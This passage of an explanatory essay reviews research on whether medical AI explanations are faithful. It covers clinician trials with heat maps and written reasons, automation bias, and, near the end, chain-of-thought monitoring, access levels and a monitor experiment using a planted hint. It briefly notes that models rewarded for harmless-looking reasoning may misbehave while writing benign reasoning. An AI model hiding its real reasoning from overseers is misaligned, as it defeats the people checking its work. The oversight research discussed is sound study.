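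Newer models can have the same weakness. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) selected chest X-rays so that disease always matched the way the image was acquired. The model scored 97.9% while this link held and about 40% once it was broken. Because the link was deliberate, the result shows how badly a model can fail, not how often models do. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large models for microscope images of tissue, using samples from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the images more by centre than by biology. A model that can recognise a centre doesn't necessarily base its diagnosis on it, but when the testers deliberately linked centres to diagnoses, models with easier access to such technical cues tended to make more errors.

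### One X-ray or thousands

Janizek told the Allen School that a model might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images." A doctor with one patient is therefore less able to spot these problems than an auditor with thousands.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps could help that doctor. They trained two networks of different designs on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then collected 303,768 decisions from each at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. The researchers scored each heat map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

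E = (share of the highlighting inside the chest) / (share of the image the chest fills)

A score of 1 means the highlighting is no more concentrated on the chest than it would be by chance. If sensible-looking maps accompanied correct findings, E should be higher for real findings than for false alarms. For the network with the more precise heat maps, the table gives each score's AUC for distinguishing real findings from false alarms (0.5 is no better than guessing).

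| Hospital | Heat map concentrated on the chest | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heat maps were useless for detecting errors at two of the three sites and worse than the network's confidence at all of them. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half of the findings with the highest confidence cut that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50.3%. Combining the two signals did not help either. A rule tuned at the NIH made error detection in Hanoi slightly worse, because the relation between sensible maps and correct answers was reversed there.

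The maps may have been faithful despite these failures. For this network, the underlying map adds up to the network's score, apart from a constant, so it does show where the evidence for that score lay. But a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence inside the chest, which the network has misread, so a faithful explanation of where the evidence lay may not reveal that the model was wrong.

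The study used a narrow measure of whether a map is sensible. That measure would catch a network that relied on a marker in the corner, but not one that looked at the wrong part of the lung. Chapagai and colleagues also did not ask radiologists to use the maps. Still, this study and the COVID-19 study together suggest that the error-detection argument is stronger for developers and auditors, who can look for patterns and test them, than for a doctor looking at one highlighted X-ray.

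### Better results from a less accurate model

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley and colleagues argue that a model doctors can understand may do patients more good than a more accurate black box. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and people respond to a model's advice differently from their own judgement or a colleague's. They often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, a habit psychologists call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

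An invented example shows how this could outweigh accuracy. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own, a black box is right 90% of the time, and a readable model is right 85% of the time. Doctors follow the black box in half of their cases and the readable model in nine out of ten. If they are no better at choosing when to follow one than the other, and simply follow at random, their final accuracy is:

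Black box: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5%

Readable model: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 75% = 84%

The readable model does better overall even though it is less accurate. But it loses this advantage once doctors follow the black box in more than 60% of cases, so the argument depends on measuring quantities such as how often doctors follow the black box.

Hatherley and colleagues add that developers have a reason to build readable models even if doctors prefer them only out of prejudice, because a system helps nobody if doctors don't use it. This is sensible advice for a company launching a product next year, but it is weaker as a permanent rule, since a hospital could also try to change the prejudice by showing doctors the results of good trials.

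*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments that support part of this case. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

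Neither experiment involved medicine, and neither shows that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people which features influenced a model has brought little or no improvement. He thinks this is because such displays have not made the models easier to understand, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce overreliance. He may be right, but his reasoning makes it hard to refute the claim that explanations help, because anyone can dismiss a failed explanation as not a real one.

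Better evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to a black box or to a less accurate readable model and followed their patients. A third group should get the readable model with its reasoning hidden. Without that group, nobody could tell whether any difference came from the explanations or from the simpler model making errors that were easier to spot. Hatherley and colleagues rely instead on studies of how people react to algorithms, and their conclusion is accordingly modest. They reject a blanket priority for accuracy but still think black boxes could bring medicine substantial benefits.

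This argument does not strictly require explanations to be faithful. If the problem is that doctors ignore good advice, a convincing but false explanation might persuade them just as well, although it would also persuade them to accept bad advice. Patients benefit when doctors can tell good advice from bad, and a justification can be enough to let them do so, as it was in responses C and D.

### What a patient needs to know

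The woman with chest pain has to decide whether to have a scan and, if it shows a clot, whether to take blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. She needs to know what the doctors suspect, how sure they are, what the treatment could do to her and what her alternatives are. Most of this is ordinary medical information that does not depend on how the model works.

The exception is how sure the doctors are. If the hospital told the woman in response B that a computer had independently confirmed her family doctor's guess, she would think the diagnosis had more support than it did. To avoid this mistake, the hospital needs to know what the model relied on, even if the patient never asks.

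A hospital can present a textbook rationale that the model did not use without deceiving the patient, as long as it doesn't claim that the model used it. A doctor who says "Your operation and your swollen calf make a clot likely" is giving medical reasons that she can check and accept as her own. But if a chatbot writes "I reached this diagnosis because of your operation and your swollen calf", that statement is about its process, and in response B it is false. A hospital or developer that shows patients such statements is deceiving them if it knows the statements are often false, and misleading them even if it doesn't.

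The hospital could solve much of this problem with honest wording, by labeling the text as medical reasons for the diagnosis and adding that the system may have reached it differently. A patient like Alice, who is deciding about chemotherapy, would lose nothing from such a label.

Buijsman summarises several philosophers who think that patients are owed more than accuracy. Chan holds that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Vredenburgh defends a right to informed self-advocacy, the ability to work out how to get what one needs from a system of rules and to challenge its mistakes afterwards.

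A justification that the doctor endorses could meet Chan's requirement, but patients need a faithful account to advocate for themselves. Suppose a model gives a patient low priority for a kidney transplant, and the stated reason is her weak heart. She spends six months improving her fitness, but the model had ranked her low for missing appointments, which she missed because she had no transport. The stated reason was medically reasonable, but it led her to work on the wrong problem and kept her from raising the objection that might have changed the decision.

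Buijsman considers the less demanding alternative of telling patients what a system is meant to do, how well it performs and what biases it has. This information would help them object to the hospital's use of the system, but not to a particular decision about themselves.

### Answering for hidden reasons

A doctor can answer for a decision if she can give her own reasons for it. Suppose she reads response B, examines the woman and orders a scan because of the operation and the calf. She can defend that choice to a colleague, a patient or a court without knowing how the model works. If she accepts the model's diagnosis without examining anything, she can only say that the model is usually right.

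That answer can be reasonable, and doctors give a similar one when they rely on a laboratory result without knowing how the machine works. But a blood test gives a doctor one measurement to weigh against everything else she knows, whereas a diagnostic model weighs the evidence for her.

Responsibility also includes preventing the next mistake, and a justification like the one in response D may hinder this by leading developers to look for the wrong fault. Buijsman argues that hidden reasons make such faults hard to find, although people can sometimes infer those reasons from a pattern of errors. For example, Tesla's driving software slowed cars down because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and people could work this out without an explanation from the software. Buijsman also admits that developers may not be able to fix a fault precisely even when they know its cause,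 because they often have little choice but to retrain the model on different data.

His solution is to change what the AI does. He thinks that hospitals should avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, leaving a person only to approve or reject it. An opaque system can still help in other ways, and he gives three examples:

| System | What the AI does | Who can explain the decision |
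|---|---|---|
| Sepsis diagnosis | Suggests possible diagnoses and further tests | The doctor, from the test results |
| Breast screening in Sweden | Reads each scan separately from one radiologist, and either can refer the patient for follow-up | The radiologist, and the doctors who do the follow-up |
| Health insurance claims | Pays claims that score high enough | The employee who reviews every other claim without AI |

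In the insurance example, the AI can approve a claim but never reject one, so the model doesn't need to explain its decisions because anyone with a reason to complain can complain to a person. Fewer medical decisions can be handled this way, because a wrong "yes" can also hurt the patient. For example, an unnecessary cancer referral may lead to weeks of worry and a biopsy.

The sepsis example leaves a gap too, because a system that suggests tests also influences the diagnosis through the tests it leaves out. If it suggested only a phlegm culture for the woman with the clot, the doctor could fully explain an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia from the result. Buijsman's proposal assumes that doctors stay good at choosing tests, but they may not if a machine chooses for them every day.

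He also accepts that if an opaque system gives better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. The arguments from autonomy and self-advocacy would remain, so he still sees reason to look for a role in which people can explain the decision.

### Doctors rationalise too

One objection to requiring faithful explanations is that doctors don't give them either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate accounts of why they did something. Studies of people with a severed connection between the two halves of the brain found that the half that controls speech made up explanations for actions the other half had started. A doctor who diagnoses a clot after reading the same referral letter may sincerely believe that the swollen calf convinced her, even if the letter did.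 If hospitals accept her account, it seems unfair to reject the model's.

One of the three replies Barez and colleagues give is that people in critical jobs face checks on what they say, such as official documents and licensing, while developers often use a model's chain of thought without any check. This is true today, but it could change, since a hospital could check a model's claims against the patient's chart and license the model as well. Those checks would also mostly test whether the reasons are good and the answers are right. Medicine has never had a way to confirm what led a doctor to a diagnosis, and has relied on second opinions and patients' outcomes instead. So this reply supports checking models, but not a special demand that their explanations be faithful.

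Barez and colleagues also argue that training can teach a model, even by accident, to separate its real thoughts from its stated reasons, which people don't normally learn to do. For example, when developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to write harmless reasoning and misbehave anyway. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may also write her notes with a lawyer in mind. But the colleagues who judge her account share years of training and experience with her, so they have some idea of when to doubt it. Nobody has comparable experience with a new model, and the same model may repeat one hidden fault in hundreds of hospitals. This is the best of the three replies, because it gives a reason to trust a model's account less than a doctor's until someone has tested it.

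Their remaining reply is that we may inspect a model's internal activity at will, but not a person's thoughts. This shows that a higher standard for models would be permissible, not that hospitals need one, and Barez and colleagues themselves say that the most detailed methods of inspection often scale poorly. Simpler tests are already available, though. For example, a hospital can rerun a model on a case without the referral letter, which it can't do with a doctor who has already read the letter.

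## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A doctor on a night shift sees a model's diagnosis, perhaps with some reasons, and has to decide what to do. She will not rerun the model with the referral letter removed before deciding. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one should reject it. For example, she might read "pneumonia" and send the woman with the clot home with antibiotics. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that was right.

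An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will reduce under-reliance but increase automation bias. If the model is usually right, clinicians' average accuracy will still rise, and it will look as if the explanation helped them judge the advice. The most useful experiments therefore record clinicians' decisions rather than their stated trust in the system, and separately analyze the cases where the advice was wrong.

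### Heat maps and marked scans

The best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They worked on two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw an explanation with each prediction. Medical Xpress (2023) describes these explanations as heat maps.

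Adding the reported changes to the clinicians' accuracy without AI gives these figures:

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps raised it by about two points, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps might have no effect when the advice is biased or might reverse more than half of the drop, but they are unlikely to reverse all of it. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern.

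In an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, heat maps added little to the benefit of the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this experiment among the more reliable ones. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

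A trial reported in October 2026 had a better result. In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), 50 radiologists and 75 less expert clinicians looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with only the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. When its prediction was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For someone who gets 80% of scans right unaided, that would mean getting about 88% right.

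This comparison combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and it leaves out the scans the AI got wrong. An earlier version of the study, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), is more informative about the annotations themselves. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Rejecting correct advice also did more harm overall than accepting incorrect advice, partly because an AI that is right on 40 of 50 scans gives readers four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept incorrect advice.

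An annotation may help because it marks a suspected bleed, which the reader can check by looking at that spot in the image. This would work even if the network had based its prediction on another part of the image, so the trial's result doesn't depend on the annotations being faithful.

### Written reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the longer explanations a language model can write help doctors. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing in the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. Of these three, one group received a short answer, another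 a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, and the third a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the radiologists working alone, 9.7 points higher than the list group and 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors.

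But the groups did not receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The advantage remained in a statistical model that accounted for whether each piece of advice was right, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this second check discards the cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

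The trial mostly compares brief reasons with long ones, because the short answer also included reasons. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version. In the published example, a woman has a mass in one eye and others in her liver, and the short answer lists both as signs of a cancer that has spread from the eye.

The clearest evidence about error-catching is how often the radiologists' own diagnosis matched the model's:

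| Format of the advice | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who read the short answer. Those who read the list accepted most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases look like a complete set, so a doctor stops thinking of others. But each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and they were not the same cases across formats, so the mistakes in the list may also have been more tempting.

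The step-by-step group also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained errors (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%). If the radiologists had been checking the explanation closely, its errors should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. They may instead have compared the diagnosis with their own reading of the scan and paid less attention to the explanation.

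Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a larger experiment using photographs of skin. They compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, and reasons written by a language model. A different network had made the prediction, so the language model's reasons justified the answer but did not describe how that network worked.

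In one part of the study, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Written reasons changed the participants' accuracy more than a bare prediction did, in both directions:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
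| AI wrong | -14.6 points | -21.1 points |
| All photographs | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

In one case the AI mistook an irregular mole for melanoma, and the language model wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That is a real warning sign of melanoma, but irregular moles can have it too, which a layperson had no way of knowing. The overall result still favours written reasons because the AI was usually right. At these rates, written reasons would do worse than a bare prediction only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. A company that tested its product on average accuracy alone would add written reasons, making users more likely to believe the AI's mistakes.

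In the other part, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each of 12 photographs, giving up to three possibilities. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The physicians gained most when the AI gave its prediction with no explanation. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead the physicians as it did the laypeople.

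Medical training may explain this difference, but the tasks differed too. The laypeople were right 70% of the time, so bad advice could lower their accuracy a lot. If the physicians were right about 11.5% of the time on the photographs that the AI got wrong, bad advice could lower their accuracy on those photographs by at most 11.5 points. Xu, Hu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly.

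They also had some participants give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. Both physicians and laypeople did worse with wrong advice when it came first. The review *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* likewise reports that people rely less on bad advice if they must first commit to their own judgement. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy and late ones hardly did, because the doctors had already made up their minds. A hospital that makes doctors decide first may therefore reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance. The better order depends on how often the AI is right and how much each kind of mistake harms patients.

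### Whether the explanations had to be true

None of these trials varied faithfulness while keeping everything else the same. The closest attempt is a small experiment by He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. They built a black box that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, and a separate tool that lists how much each fact or pair of facts about the patient raised or lowered the recommended dose.

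Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and at least a week later with both the dose and the explanation. On average, their doses differed from a specialist panel's by 1.14 units, then 1.01, then 0.89. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose at every step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10, including among the four more senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

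For ten cases, He and colleagues then replaced the explanations with false ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the list so that each fact about the patient appeared with the effect of a different fact. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed. Junior clinicians were affected most. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so some of the fall may be in confidence only.

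This shows that the content of an explanation can matter, not just its presence. It doesn't show that faithfulness matters, because the shuffled explanations were false accounts of the model and also made no medical sense. Experts had checked that none described a plausible clinical situation. An absurd reason could have put clinicians off even if they didn't care how the model chose the dose.

The explanations that helped may not have been very faithful either. He and colleagues had adjusted the explanation tool until its output agreed with medical knowledge. One patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. According to the original tool, this combination lowered the new recommendation. Doctors would expect it to raise the dose, so the team treated the result as an error and constrained the tool to show a positive effect,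 without changing the black box. If the black box really had treated the combination as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation had revealed a dangerous fault and the corrected one hid it. Agreement with the experts' choice of important factors rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, but this measures the explanations' plausibility, not their faithfulness.

The trials by Jabbour and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues measure whether adding a particular display to a particular model changes decisions, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying that product. Jabbour and colleagues' result can't show that faithful explanations fail to protect doctors from biased models, because a heat map may give a poor account of what a network used. The gain in Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step group can't be credited to faithfulness either, because nobody tested whether GPT-4's written steps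 had led to its diagnoses, and their paper cites evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful.

The gap exists partly because some researchers study whether explanations are faithful to the model, while others study how explanations affect doctors' decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, observe that studies of explanation often rely on automated measurements instead of testing people. None of the studies described earlier both ran perturbation tests and had doctors make decisions.

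A trial could combine them using the referral letters. Researchers would first find the cases in which the letter had changed the model's answer. Two groups of doctors would then see the same diagnoses with equally long and medically sound explanations, but only one group's explanations would mention the letter when it had changed the answer. If faithfulness helps, that group should reject more of the diagnoses that came from a wrong letter without rejecting more of the correct diagnoses. Mentioning a letter might make an explanation less convincing even when the letter had no effect on the answer, so a third group should read explanations that mention letters at random.

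### Learning from results

Doctors might not need explanations if they could learn from their patients' outcomes when to trust a model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, without giving reasons. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

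| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
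| Correct rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician gave it to about ten fewer of the 30 patients the AI had labelled "less sensitive" than of the others, which would mean about five fewer recoveries. When the drug did nothing, physicians still rated it moderately effective, and rated it higher for the patients the AI had labelled sensitive.

The physicians also missed evidence against the labels because they followed them. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. Hospital doctors who treat every patient a model flags have the same problem.

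The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues note that the physicians probably assumed someone had already validated the AI. None of the physicians received an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether one would have helped. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on individual doctors to find a model's faults from their own patients.

The hospital could collect the results and show them to its doctors. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 272 people received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, particularly when the AI was confident but wrong, though they did not report understanding the system any better. Being told the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants'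 decisions.

The experiment appears to be the one in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). Participants made 40 predictions about individuals from tables of their characteristics, helped by an AI that was right 80% of the time, and earned a bonus for doing well. Diagnosing patients is a different task, so the result needs to be tested in a trial with doctors. The experiment also compared only ways of reporting performance, so it doesn't show whether a record of similar cases would work better than a written medical argument.

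Such a record is useful even if nobody knows how the model works. The emergency doctor might read that the model was right about 14 of the last 25 patients with chest pain after an operation, and decide to order a scan regardless of what the model wrote about the X-ray. But someone has to choose which patients count as similar, and a record that matches them by age and symptoms won't show the doctor that a referral letter is wrong.

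### When a less accurate model leads to better decisions

The trials measure two things that a simple formula can combine with a model's own accuracy. If T is the share of patients who end up with the right diagnosis after a doctor has reviewed the model's answer, then:

T = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dc

Here a is the model's accuracy, f is the chance that the doctor replaces a right answer with a wrong one, d is the chance that she notices an error, and c is the chance that she then finds the right answer. The first term of the sum is the share of cases in which the model is right and she keeps its answer, and the second is the share in which the model is wrong and she corrects it.

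Take an invented choice between two models, with f = 0.01 and c = 0.6 for both. Model A is right 92% of the time but gives unfaithful reasons, and doctors notice only 10% of its errors:

T = 0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.916

Model B explains itself faithfully but is right only 88% of the time. Its right answers contribute 0.88 × 0.99 = 0.871, and its repaired errors contribute 0.12 × 0.6 × d. To overtake Model A, doctors have to notice more than about 62% of its errors. The smaller the sacrifice of accuracy, the easier this becomes:

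| Accuracy of Model B | Share of its errors that doctors must notice to match Model A |
|---|---|
| 91% | 27% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 88% | 62% |
| 85% | 82% |

The top two rows correspond to the loss of one or two points that Hase and Potts usually saw when they trained models to disclose what had influenced them. If doctors otherwise noticed only one error in ten, faithful explanations would not have to be very good at revealing errors to justify a loss that small.

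Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial did far better than that, rejecting about 70% of the wrong diagnoses after reading a step-by-step argument. That rate would be enough for Model B at 88%. But they also rejected 69% to 75% after reading the short answer. If doctors notice 70% of Model A's errors too, its joint accuracy rises to 0.944, while Model B would reach only 0.943 even if doctors noticed every error it made. The comparison depends on how many more errors doctors notice with faithful explanations than without, and no trial has measured that difference.

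Doctors can catch even more of an AI's errors when they examine the evidence, such as a scan, themselves. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared an AI with radiologists on head scans from several hospitals. The radiologists diagnosed all 45 cases of bleeding that the AI missed, but they missed 12 cases that the AI detected. The reported percentages imply about 1,100 cases of bleeding in total, so the radiologists missed about 1.1% of those the AI detected, close to the invented value of f.

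For the harder diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, f was much larger. Radiologists failed to give the right answer in 6% to 9% of the cases where the step-by-step advice was right, and in 10% to 19% of those where the short answer was right. With Model A, cutting f from 10% to 5% would raise joint accuracy by 4.6 points, and noticing all of its errors instead of none would raise it by 4.8. Gaube and colleagues' finding that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance fits this calculation. A justification that persuades doctors to keep right answers can therefore raise joint accuracy nearly as much as perfect error detection, even if it is unfaithful, as long as it doesn't also persuade them to keep wrong ones.

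The chance of finding the right answer after noticing an error, c, also varies with the task. If a layperson is choosing only between melanoma and a harmless mole, rejecting "melanoma" means choosing the right answer, so c is 1. A family doctor who rejects the AI's name for a rash still has to find the right one among hundreds, and the physicians in the skin study found it on their own about one time in nine. Faithful explanations may help such a doctor realise she should call a dermatologist, but the formula includes that benefit only if the dermatologist's answer is treated as hers.

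The formula also treats a and d as separate, though they may be linked. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for early cancer in the esophagus. Those who changed a decision for the worse after wrong AI advice tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessments were often unstable in the same cases. If the same cases are hard for both doctors and models, a more accurate model may eliminate the errors that doctors would have caught anyway and leave the ones they would miss. Its advantage would then be smaller when doctors review its output than in a test without them.

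In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues considered the general case of a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or takes the time to solve the problem alone. They showed that a slightly less accurate AI can produce better joint results if its mistakes fall where the person knows to check. They trained models for the joint result instead of for accuracy and got improvements on several datasets, but they calculated these for an assumed user who decides sensibly when to rely on the AI, which the doctors in the trials above often failed to do. The assumed user also needed to know only when the AI was likely to be wrong, and well-calibrated confidence or a record of similar cases might reveal that even if the AI gave no reasons.

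## When stated reasoning is used for oversight

The user in Bansal and colleagues' calculations only has to decide whether to accept an answer. A hospital's safety lead has to decide whether to keep using the whole system, switch it off or ask the developer to repair it. A good medical argument is much less useful for this kind of oversight. The one in response B supports the right diagnosis for one patient but doesn't help the safety lead anticipate wrong guesses in other patients' letters.

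A faithful account would warn the safety lead about the letters, but an incomplete one might too if a second program read it and flagged something odd. And a faithful account does not help if no reader can see the fault in it. Overseers therefore also care about monitorability, which is how well a person or program can detect a given fault by reading a model's reasoning and output.

### Four properties and four levels of access

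In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties that people easily confuse. The last column applies them to response D, in which the model copied the letter's wrong guess of pneumonia.

| Property | Question | Response D |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the overseer read any reasoning? | Yes |
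| Faithfulness | Does the reasoning reflect the computation behind the answer? | No, it omits the letter |
| Monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect a particular fault more often than a simple baseline? | Perhaps for the wrong diagnosis, but hardly for the copying |
| Localizability | Can researchers find a small part of the network that controls the behaviour? | Nobody has looked |

Monitorability depends on the text, who reads it, and the kind of fault. A radiologist might spot a misread X-ray in an explanation that a language model would accept, and both might miss that a letter had determined the answer.

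It also depends on what the reader can get hold of. Li and colleagues describe four levels of access, and each step away from the model's computation can remove information or distort it:

| Level | What the overseer can examine | Who usually can |
|---|---|---|
| I | The network's internal activations | The developer, or anyone running an open model |
| II | The raw chain of thought | The same people |
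| III | A summary or filtered version of it | Some paying customers |
| IV | The explanation on the user's screen | Doctors and patients |

A hospital that buys a commercial product normally sees level IV, and its technical staff may be able to get level III. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but withheld the raw text, while Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary might omit a sentence that expressed doubt, or make a muddled argument look coherent.

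Developers have reasons not to publish a model's raw chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer. They propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments.

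A hospital can reach levels I and II by running an open model on its own computers, but that model may be less accurate. In practice, the choice between accuracy and faithfulness can therefore become a choice between a stronger product that only the company can inspect and a weaker one that the hospital can inspect itself.

### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

Li and colleagues ran two experiments to show that evidence for one property can't replace evidence for another. In the first, they gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 398 general-knowledge and science questions, with and without a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. With the sentence, the model chose the professor's option 112 times. It had answered 48 of those questions correctly without the sentence, so the sentence probably changed its answer. For example, when asked what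 Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem referred to, the model correctly chose pilgrimage without the sentence, but chose the rebuilding of trade routes when told that the professor favoured that option.

GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor. For each of 22 cases, it read the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, and had to decide whether the professor's opinion had changed the model's answer. It had in 11 of them, and GPT-5.4 classified all 22 correctly.

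A rule that looked only at the final answer also classified all 22 cases correctly. Every changed case ended in the professor's wrong option and every other case in the correct one, so anyone with the answer key could sort them without reading the reasoning. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the reasoning helped. A hospital would also not have the answer key when it needed the monitor, because a doctor who already knows that the woman has a clot doesn't need a program to flag "pneumonia" as suspicious. With only 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's accuracy starts at 84.6%, and the cases came from a set that Li and colleagues had selected based on results from earlier tests of the network.

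Those tests tried to find where in the network the professor's opinion took effect. The researchers copied internal activations from the run without the professor into the run with him, and measured how far this restored the correct answer's lead over the wrong one:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

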